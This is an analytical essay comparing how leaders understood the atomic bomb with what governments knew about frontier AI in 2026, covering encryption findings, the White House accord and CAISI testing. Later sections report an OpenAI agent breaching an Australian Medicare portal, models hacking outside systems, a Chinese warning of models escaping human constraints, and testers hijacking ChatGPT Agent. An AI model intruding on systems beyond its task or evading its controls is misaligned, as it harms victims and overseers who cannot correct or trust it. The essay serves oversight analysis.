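The main weakness of this method is that these numbers are invented, because nobody knew the odds. Between 1939 and 1941 the advisers' estimate rose by a factor of more than 30,000. Frisch and Peierls's physics justified a large rise, but a minister could not have told how much of it came from physics and how much from hope. The people who know enough to estimate the probability are often the people who want the money, and they can also raise the answer by describing a bigger loss. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability will seem to justify the spending. People who warn against a technology can exaggerate losses too, so the method does not consistently favour either side.

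The formula also leaves out any harm the precaution itself might do. A British bomb might have deterred Germany but also helped to start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Ministers who wanted to count that harm would have had to subtract it from the benefit, but nobody gave them an estimate of it in 1941.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a government can easily change or stop a technology early on, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the government knows, factories, careers and military plans depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive.

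The American bomb project followed this pattern quite closely. In 1940, when his advisers did not know whether a bomb was possible, Roosevelt could have stopped the project by cancelling a few research contracts. By the time Stimson warned Truman of the dangers in April 1945, it was far enough along to go ahead without a decision from the president.

Still, the dilemma is weaker when researchers can work out the harm from the technology's purpose. Frisch and Peierls foresaw the harm to civilians before anyone had separated enough uranium for a bomb, and biologists have warned against mirror bacteria that nobody can yet make. In both cases, governments had some of the knowledge they needed while the technology was still easy to control. Harm is harder to foresee when a technology has no single purpose, because nobody can list its uses in advance.

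Collingridge advised accepting that forecasts will be poor and making decisions that are easy to reverse. The recombinant DNA guidelines fit this advice, since NIH could relax them when the feared accidents did not happen. Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb project in stages, but these were harder to reverse than they looked because by 1942 the people advising him on it were also running it.

### The case for deference

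Leaders who overrule scientists have done harm as well. The chemist Michael Polanyi argued in his 1962 essay *The Republic of Science* that scientists make progress by each choosing a problem and adjusting to what the others find, like people working on a jigsaw puzzle together. If one person directs them, the group can do no more than that person can think of. A minister who picks the promising experiments will mostly pick the ones he can understand.

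Polanyi's argument is strong for basic research but much weaker for a decision to build a weapon, which already involves central direction and huge amounts of public money. Scientists can choose their own problems without also deciding how the state uses the results.

Lysenko's suppression of Soviet genetics is the standard warning against political judgement of science. Lysenko promised to improve harvests quickly, and Stalin personally edited the speech Lysenko gave denouncing genetics on 31 July 1948. Soviet universities then stopped teaching the subject, and many biologists lost their jobs. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had already died in prison in 1943. Soviet genetics did not properly recover until after 1964.

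Lysenko's career shows why a leader should not settle a scientific question by decree, but it does not show that Stalin should simply have deferred to a scientist. In a sense he did, because Lysenko was a favoured adviser who made bold promises and had a patron who would not let others check them. Snow described a similar arrangement. A layman could also have judged Lysenko's record, since a farmer does not need genetics to see that a crop has failed. But Soviet officials had little chance to use that evidence, because reporting the failures was dangerous.

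## Would leaders who understood have acted with more restraint?

A leader who learns to judge researchers' claims well may build a weapon sooner. The MAUD report of July 1941 was the best account of the atomic bomb that any government had, and it helped start the British and American programmes. German physicists never gave their government anything comparable, and Germany never began a full-scale effort to build one. If understanding mostly makes governments go faster, a slow and ignorant government may be safer.

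### Stalin before and after Hiroshima

The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, and nobody acted on it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway attributes this to the German army's advance on the city and to Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, who suspected that the report was a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942 after consulting several scientists who, according to The New York Review of Books, were not told about the intelligence. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, saw the MAUD report that autumn and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought.

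The project stayed small even so. Holloway estimates that it had about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more. By then spies had supplied a fairly detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. They also reported that the Americans would test it in July and expected a yield of 5,000 tons of TNT, less than a quarter of what the Nagasaki bomb later produced.

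On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, although he did not yet know where he would get the uranium. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people. The end of the war freed some resources, which cannot explain the timing because the request for 400 people came after Germany's surrender.

Stalin had known for years that a bomb was probably feasible. After Hiroshima he saw that it was more destructive than he had expected, and he concluded that the Americans would use it to pressure him, though he did not expect a war soon. In 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's book on Stalin and the bomb, reports that Washington never devised a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. Soviet negotiators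 took a hard line anyway. They also knew from the spy Klaus Fuchs that the Americans had only nine bombs in 1946.

### Threats from people who understood

Churchill's record after Potsdam, where he talked of blotting out Moscow, is stronger evidence against the idea that understanding brings restraint. In March 1946 he called it "criminal madness" to hand atomic secrets to the United Nations. According to the Churchill Archive essay, in November 1947 he wanted to give Stalin an ultimatum to leave Eastern Europe or see Moscow and other cities destroyed. He made a similar suggestion about Berlin the following April, by which time he plainly no longer thought of the bomb as a slightly better explosive.

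Churchill changed his mind after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Six months later he proposed "a parley at the summit", and he spent his last years in office seeking one. He had known since 1945 what a bomb could do to a city, but now London could be the target. Even so, he approved a British hydrogen bomb in 1954, partly so that Washington would listen when Britain urged caution.

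The philosopher Bertrand Russell reached a similar position despite his pacifist sympathies. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) quotes a man who heard him argue that America should attack the Soviet Union before it got the bomb, because a later war between two nuclear powers would be far worse. Russell was willing to consider something so terrible because he understood the danger of such a war very well.

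American ignorance may have helped keep the peace. Most officials thought a Soviet bomb was many years away, so they felt little urgency about stopping it. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible information about Soviet progress could have become a reason for war. They also list other obstacles to war, including a war-weary public, the small number of American bombs and the lack of known targets, so ignorance was at most one of several causes.

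### Restraint in using the bomb and in building it

Some of the best-informed people wanted restraint. Anderson pressed Churchill for international control in 1944. That September, Bush and Conant told Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections.

But General Groves knew the project at least as well as they did, and he opposed giving up the bomb unless war was abolished first. He also thought the Soviet Union too backward to build one soon. These men disagreed about the Russians, so their technical knowledge did not settle the matter.

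Truman took personal control of the atomic bomb after Nagasaki and never used another. Seeing what the bomb did to people seems to have made him reluctant to use it again, but he went on building bombs and later approved the hydrogen bomb. He did not follow production closely, and in 1947 he was visibly shocked to learn how few bombs the United States had.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans

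The American government did once propose to give up its bombs. In January 1946 Byrnes, by then secretary of state, set up a committee under Acheson and Lilienthal. Its consultants, led by Oppenheimer, finished a detailed plan in March.

The consultants wanted a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium mines and carry out all the work that could lead to a weapon, because they thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a great advantage by seizing the ones on its territory. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants hoped nobody could easily turn into a bomb. The United States would hand over its plants in stages and its bombs at the end.

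The consultants admitted that a country could reverse denaturing with enough effort. Groves and several scientists soon criticised the plan for relying on it, and it has never worked as the consultants hoped.

Truman gave the job of presenting the plan to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress trusted him. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, says that Baruch's one major change was to insist that punishment for violators be certain and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto it. Zaidi and Dafoe find that he also returned mining and refining to private companies and wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

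The survey was probably the more serious problem. The Carnegie Endowment notes that America would guarantee to eliminate its entire stockpile, but only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. The Soviet Union would therefore reveal its secrets first, and America could still walk away. Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Russians had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

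Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered within days with a plan that put the burden on the Americans. Every country would ban atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months. The veto would remain, and each state would punish its own violators. Baruch concentrated on abolishing the veto, although Acheson and others pointed out that it hardly mattered, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, which no veto could prevent. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which observers took as a refusal.

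Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have prevented it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Stalin had already committed himself to a weapon, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many officials in Washington believed they could stay ahead for years and saw no need for a bargain. Better intelligence might have changed their minds, but it could also have won support for people who wanted to attack first.

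### Germany's decision and the mistaken race

Germany decided in the first half of 1942 not to pursue an atomic bomb. *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, by the historian Mark Walker, describes a review that winter which found that bombs would come too late to affect the war. The army then gave up the project. In June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he would need to build a bomb, and Heisenberg named a very small sum. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Speer's later recollection that the physicists "didn't want to put much into it". Speer backed the V-2 rocket, which cost two billion marks, while the uranium research cost about ten million.

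Historians disagree about how hard the physicists tried. Walker thinks they did as much as they could with the materials they had. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) replies that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. It argues that the Germans never worked out how a bomb would function, which Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days, and that nobody in government asked them to. On both accounts, Germany had no large programme. Roosevelt approved the full-scale American programme in the same month that Speer lost interest.

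On this evidence, the wartime race was a mistake. The refugee physicists' fear of a German bomb led to nuclear weapons years before anyone would have paid for them in peacetime. Walker accepts much of this in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, arguing that without the fear of a German bomb there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no arms race immediately afterwards.

But nobody could safely have assumed this in 1941. Germany had not yet made its decision when Churchill and Roosevelt made theirs. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was beyond German means, and that even if Germany had started an aggressive project by about mid-1940, it would have had only a small chance of having a few plutonium bombs in 1944. In the autumn of 1941 no one in London or Washington knew whether such a project had begun. Plokhy reports in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic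 Bomb* that German physicists also worried more and more about an American bomb.

The criticism is fairer for the later years of the war. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account from Military History Now, says the British knew by the summer of 1942 that heavy water, a material for reactors, was going from Norway to just two German addresses. That suggested small experiments. Apparently nobody told the Americans, but this evidence would not have been enough to justify stopping anyway. By late 1944 the evidence was better, and the project no longer depended on the German threat that had been the reason for starting it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after hearing that there was no German bomb to deter, but no other scientist on the project did the same.

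### No bomb, a later bomb, or diplomacy first

Three different alternatives tend to get mixed up when people say that wiser leaders would have done better.

A world with no bomb is the least plausible alternative. After the discovery of fission, physicists in several countries pursued the same ideas. In 1941 two Soviet scientists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated a critical mass of ten kilograms without seeing the MAUD report. To prevent the bomb, several governments would have had to refuse it for decades, each trusting the others to do the same.

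A later bomb is much more plausible. The American project depended on wartime money, and the Soviet one was small until Hiroshima. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without intelligence from the West, but more slowly. We can only guess how long the delay would have been and whether it would have helped. Stalin died in 1953, and his successors might have been easier to bargain with. But Zaidi and Dafoe think radical plans for control were considered in 1946 partly because people had just lived through a terrible war and seen what the bomb could do. A weapon first tested in peacetime might have caused less alarm.

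Better intelligence about Germany, or more doubt about whether a bomb would work, might have produced that delay. A deeper understanding of the weapon in 1941 probably would not have, since Frisch and Peierls had that understanding and still wanted to go ahead.

In the remaining alternative, the Americans build the bomb on the same schedule but talk to Stalin before using it. Holloway shared Bohr's hopes for this when he began his book but had given them up by the end. He still thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly at Potsdam that both countries were working on the bomb and would have to discuss it after the war. That might have reduced some of the later mistrust, though Holloway admits Stalin could have taken it as a threat. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking alone would have produced international control. They think it would have taken much larger changes, such as Stalin's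 death in 1945 or a Soviet Union content with a junior place in the world.

A later bomb is the alternative outcome best supported by the evidence. Truman could have tried diplomacy first, but that would probably have improved relations slightly without preventing the arms race.

Early understanding is most likely to help when someone has a plan other than going faster. The biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA in 1974 named the experiments they wanted stopped, and their colleagues complied. Bohr warned of an arms race in 1944, but he did not say how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing bombs. Stimson described the problem clearly to Truman in April 1945, but Zaidi and Dafoe find that officials gave international control little serious thought for months afterwards. The first detailed plan was ready in March 1946, seven months into Stalin's crash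 programme. Even an earlier plan would have had to offer Stalin something, and Truman had no proposal to make when he spoke to him about the weapon at Potsdam.

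## What do governments know about frontier AI, and when do they learn it?

Churchill took the atomic bomb more seriously after the desert test, and Stalin did after Hiroshima. No single test can show how much frontier AI's abilities matter, because they arrive one model at a time and across many kinds of task. What a government knows, and when, therefore depends heavily on what the labs choose to tell it. In 2026, labs told the American government about one problem before the models behind it went on sale, but the Australian government didn't hear about another for three months.

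### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Writers on AI policy often draw lessons from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so, on subjects from the early years of a new technology to security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, that people disagree about the risks, and that the technology is developing quickly in an uncertain direction.

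Hatz thinks these objections miss how most authors use the comparison between nuclear technology and AI. They borrow concepts from it, look for policies that failed, and use it to get people to consider ambitious proposals that would otherwise sound naive. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be much alike. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because of some difference between them is also useful.

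This is a reasonable defence, but Hatz's method favours it. She looked for works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, and left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging much with a nuclear case. Her sample probably excludes anyone who tried the comparison and gave it up.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. It concludes that the right model depends on how AI develops. International controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and relies on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain would be more like genetic engineering, and AI that poses little risk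 would be more like the internet. The study advises caution about copying how governments handled encryption.

Vermeer finds that governments have had far more trouble controlling ideas and information than controlling objects. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, partly because governments could restrict the trade in nuclear material. A mathematical method for breaking a code, by contrast, may fit on a few pages. Frontier AI involves both objects and information. Training a model takes enormous data centres, which officials can find and count, but the finished model is a file that someone could copy.

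The differences that matter most here affect what a leader can find out. The governments that paid for the atomic bomb received reports on it, but officials may have no reports on a privately funded lab's work unless the lab sends them.

Ministers can try commercial AI products themselves, which they could not do with nuclear weapons. This helps them understand the technology, but it can also mislead them, because a lab may be using a stronger model internally.

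The public debate is also much wider than it was in 1941. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that in a leaked prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. No leader today could plausibly say, as Attlee did about the atomic bomb, that he knew absolutely nothing of the possible consequences. But leaders hear warnings and promises from the same companies and can easily pick whichever they prefer.

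### What officials say they know

Hatz has also surveyed officials, with Noemi Dreksler, Kevin Wei and Baobao Zhang. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Many felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most still supported government oversight, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between 2022 and 2023.

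The respondents were local officials who answered before any of today's models existed, so the results are weak evidence about national leaders in 2026. Surveys like this also measure how informed people feel, not how much they know. An official who has heard several experts disagree may feel less informed than one who has heard a single fluent expert, despite knowing more. A survey that asked officials to estimate what current models can do, and then checked their answers, would be much better evidence of understanding.

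Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, is harsher. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he argues that the people who make American cybersecurity policy often lack the background to evaluate it. He was writing as a critic in the middle of a dispute, and he describes staffing, which is only indirect evidence of what anyone understood. Particular cases are more useful for finding out what governments knew.

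### Three overlapping episodes

The three episodes overlapped. When President Trump announced an accord on AI safety in September, his officials had reportedly been discussing encryption with the labs for weeks or months, and the Australian government was only just learning of a breach from June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | Australia's prime minister has commented on it |
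| Summer | Labs and American officials start private talks about encryption | Press report |
| September | The Australian government learns of the breach | Press report |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies announce the accord | Public event |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One anonymous source |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes almost to a standstill | Anonymous sources |
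| 2 December | American agencies warn the public about encryption | Official statements |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say the warning was about their findings | Joint statement |

### The encryption findings

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant but may need an impossibly long time to recover them from the product. Mathematicians have not proved that the reverse calculation must be hard. People trust these systems because many clever attempts to break them have failed, so an AI model that is good at mathematics poses a threat to them.

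A weakness in an encryption system doesn't necessarily let anyone read a message. Suppose the best known attack needs 2¹²⁸ steps, and an attacker's computers can do 10¹⁸ steps a second. The attack would take about ten trillion years. A discovery that cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would make the attack hundreds of millions of times faster, but it would still take about 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computers would finish in two weeks. These figures are only an illustration, since the labs have published none like them, but they show how a lab could find a serious flaw without being able to break anything yet, and why officials might worry about the next improvement.

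In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the American government and had worked with officials on what to disclose and when. They wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so nobody outside can check how prompt the reports were.

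The government had gone public three days earlier. In a joint statement quoted in Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA alone called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two descriptions may be compatible, because in its own notice the NSA was addressing the owners of classified networks, who have to worry about an enemy recording messages now and decoding them years later.

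VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of 6 December, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, about much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to the article, the administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not tell whether all of them did.

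Reuters went further the same day, citing two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). The sources also described rules the agency had proposed to the companies. People doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry would need government security clearances, commercial users would face limits on using AI to look for flaws, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions.

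The joint statement does not mention a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a polite objection. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on 6 December that how this work proceeds, and who sees it when, was a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make". That comes close to confirming that officials were giving instructions. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four news organisations reported versions of the story within about a week. Their anonymous sources may overlap, so the reports cannot be counted as independent confirmations, but together with Altman's remark they make it likely that at least OpenAI paused.

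If the reports are right, the government did not defer to the labs. The NSA has its own codebreakers, who could judge the mathematics, and it asked the companies to stop doing something they apparently wanted to continue. In 1941 Churchill had no equivalent, established group of government physicists who had already been working on chain reactions before Frisch and Peierls wrote to anyone.

The government also learned about the findings before the models were on the market, but it learned about them from the labs. The NSA's reported wish for a first look suggests that it does not expect to hear about every future finding in time. The agency may also have reacted quickly because it specialises in codes. An unexpected advance in another subject might reach officials who had no particular reason to recognise it.

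A well-informed decision can still be a mistake. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. In the 1990s the American government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption. Hatz recounts Ord's argument, based on Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would leave rival AI teams close behind.

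The best argument for a pause is that it gives organizations more time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the switch to post-quantum encryption in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. If two of the best-equipped technology companies need months, hospitals and banks will probably need longer. Delaying an attack by even half a year could protect many of them, but only if the pause also slows down whoever would carry it out.

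Secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the NSA to judge its warning. Paoletto (2026) notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not say which systems were affected, although eight technology companies supported its call for a faster switch. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the warning. Soghoian wants the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them speak. He also thinks NIST, the federal agency that sets civilian encryption standards, should speak for the government instead of the NSA. NIST (2026) published its own statement on 3 December, a day after the NSA.

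He has a point about the NSA. A flaw that endangers American secrets may also expose foreign ones, so the agency best able to assess the findings also has a reason to keep them to itself. Cryptographers outside the labs and the government are in much the same position as American physicists in 1941, when the MAUD report sat in Briggs's safe. But officials now have a better reason for keeping quiet, because publishing the details would help attackers.

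### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported in November that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

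For those three months the government did not know about the incident, so it could not defer to OpenAI's judgement about it. The dates alone do not show whose fault the delay was. Either OpenAI knew in June and kept the information from the victim, or it found out only later because it could not keep track of what its own agents were doing, which is about as worrying. The people running the portal apparently also failed to notice the intrusion, or did not pass the news on. Intruders usually leave some trace in the systems they enter, so a government that relies entirely on the lab to report such incidents gives up its own source of information.

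This delay differs from the labs' prompt report to Washington about encryption partly in how the news reflects on the lab. A lab that has found a new mathematical weakness can present itself as a responsible discoverer, and may even impress its customers, while a lab whose agent has broken into a health portal has to admit a failure. Principal–agent theory would predict that governments hear about discoveries sooner than failures. Two cases are too few to confirm that, and Australia also had less influence over an American company than the American government did.

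The breach did little damage, but it is a warning. Unless something changes, a government that takes three months to hear about a minor intrusion has no reason to expect to hear about a serious one much faster. By November, Australia was preparing tougher rules on AI, according to Information Age.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump hosted the heads of the leading American AI companies at the White House on 29 September and published a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order Trump signed that day to replace the older term in government use.)

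The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing". According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the terms include internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and leave room for later federal legislation. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes the commitments as voluntary. When a reporter asked Trump if the accord was binding in any way, he said he thought it was "morally binding".

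Trump said that AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution and that he did not want to "stifle" it. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the industry accord to a constitution. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

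The accord relies on companies to police themselves, and critics can point to those companies' records. Basu calls the failures that led to the accord the most alarming run yet, and sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, internal controls had already failed at one of the signatories. A company may lose ground to a competitor by keeping a moral commitment, and the penalty for breaking it is some loss of reputation. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who signed the accord, told reporters that it was only "a start".

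The accord can also be defended. Officials who write detailed rules for a fast-moving technology may regulate the wrong thing, and a one-page agreement is easy to replace, which Collingridge would have approved of. Outside audits and board oversight are also worth having if the companies carry them out properly. Self-regulation worked fairly well for recombinant DNA, but NIH controlled the grants for that research, and the White House has no comparable hold over a privately funded company.

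In the transcript published as Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a reporter asked Trump who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, and he replied, "It's not AI, it's SI." When another asked what his intelligence people had told him a bad actor could do with the technology, he talked instead about what a good actor could do in medicine. He also called the executives "the smartest people in the world at what they do" and said that China's president, Xi Jinping, would admit as much.

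These answers are poor evidence of ignorance. Reporters were shouting over one another, and a president has good reasons not to repeat intelligence briefings on camera. If VandeHei's dates are right, the administration already knew something alarming about encryption and was keeping it secret, so Trump might have dodged the second question because he knew the answer. The remark about smart people is more revealing, because a leader can trust executives for being smart without having any view of what their technology will do.

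Under the accord's public terms, the government deliberately deferred to the companies, and the administration said openly that it preferred this to regulation. In private, the government may have acted quite differently. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If his report is accurate, officials were telling the public that companies would police themselves while secretly stopping some of their models.

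That would be a more considered policy than the accord suggests, but Congress and the public cannot tell which models the government stopped or why. They may oppose a law because they think it is unnecessary, or support one that duplicates what already exists. An intelligence agency is also likely to look hardest for the dangers it knows best, such as codebreaking, and might pay less attention to an AI agent that strays into a foreign health portal.

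### China's warnings

China's government took a very different tone on AI that autumn. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

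An official Chinese journal was discussing consequences, the subject that Churchill kept off the agenda in 1944, while the American president was talking about medicine and the Industrial Revolution. This does not show that China's leaders understand frontier AI better. Churchill's articles on the same theme had little effect on what he did in office. An essay in a party journal shows that editors considered the argument acceptable, and perhaps that someone senior wanted it made. The planning agency has only promised legislation, though that is closer to a decision than an essay is.

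China may also have had other motives, even if its warning was sincere. A country whose best models are somewhat behind has good reason to recommend caution to the country in the lead. The Soviet Union had a similar reason when it proposed banning atomic weapons before it had any.

The two governments' fears do not yet give them much to negotiate about. According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would look like. Hatz also discusses Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which finds that countries need a lot of trust to share complex safety technology, because sharing it risks exposing sensitive information.

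The encryption findings would fail Ding's test badly. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials wanted the work to stop partly because they feared China would steal it.

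## Which bodies can see inside frontier AI work, and what have they caught?

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, officials usually see an unreleased frontier model only if the lab agrees. Institutes in America and Britain test such models under voluntary agreements. The EU can compel companies to answer questions, but its powers mostly apply once a model is on the market. California makes labs report the risks of internal deployment to its emergency services agency, but only in summary.

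### CAISI

CAISI is the labs' main point of contact in Washington. It is part of NIST and cannot compel companies to do anything. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has never had much money. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the American government since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Labs often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still contain the knowledge, and testers who saw only refusals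 would learn little about what it could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

Experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, which has members from more than ten agencies, including the NSA and the Energy Department (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). A worrying result could therefore fairly quickly reach experts in cryptography or nuclear weapons.

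The public hears much less. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports in June that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. But CAISI's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the orders may have covered only American models, or the reports may have been exaggerated.

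CAISI's best-documented catch, which OpenAI reported in September 2025, was two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but CAISI's testers combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws after its release.

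CAISI may have missed something more serious. In June 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, writes that the department apparently acted on a tip from another company that foreign adversaries might be able to exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. If CAISI had tested Fable 5 beforehand, it either overlooked the loophole or failed to get anyone to act on it. Otherwise, the agreements had let an important model go untested. Competitors are hardly neutral informants, but they can find real problems, as physicists at the rival Los Alamos lab did when they found the fault in Livermore's X-ray laser measurements.

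CAISI's mandate also limits what it is likely to notice. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Nobody has told it to look for models that speed up AI research, or for unexpected results in mathematics. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This may conflict with its testing role, because a body that promotes an industry abroad may find it awkward to announce that one of that industry's products is dangerous.

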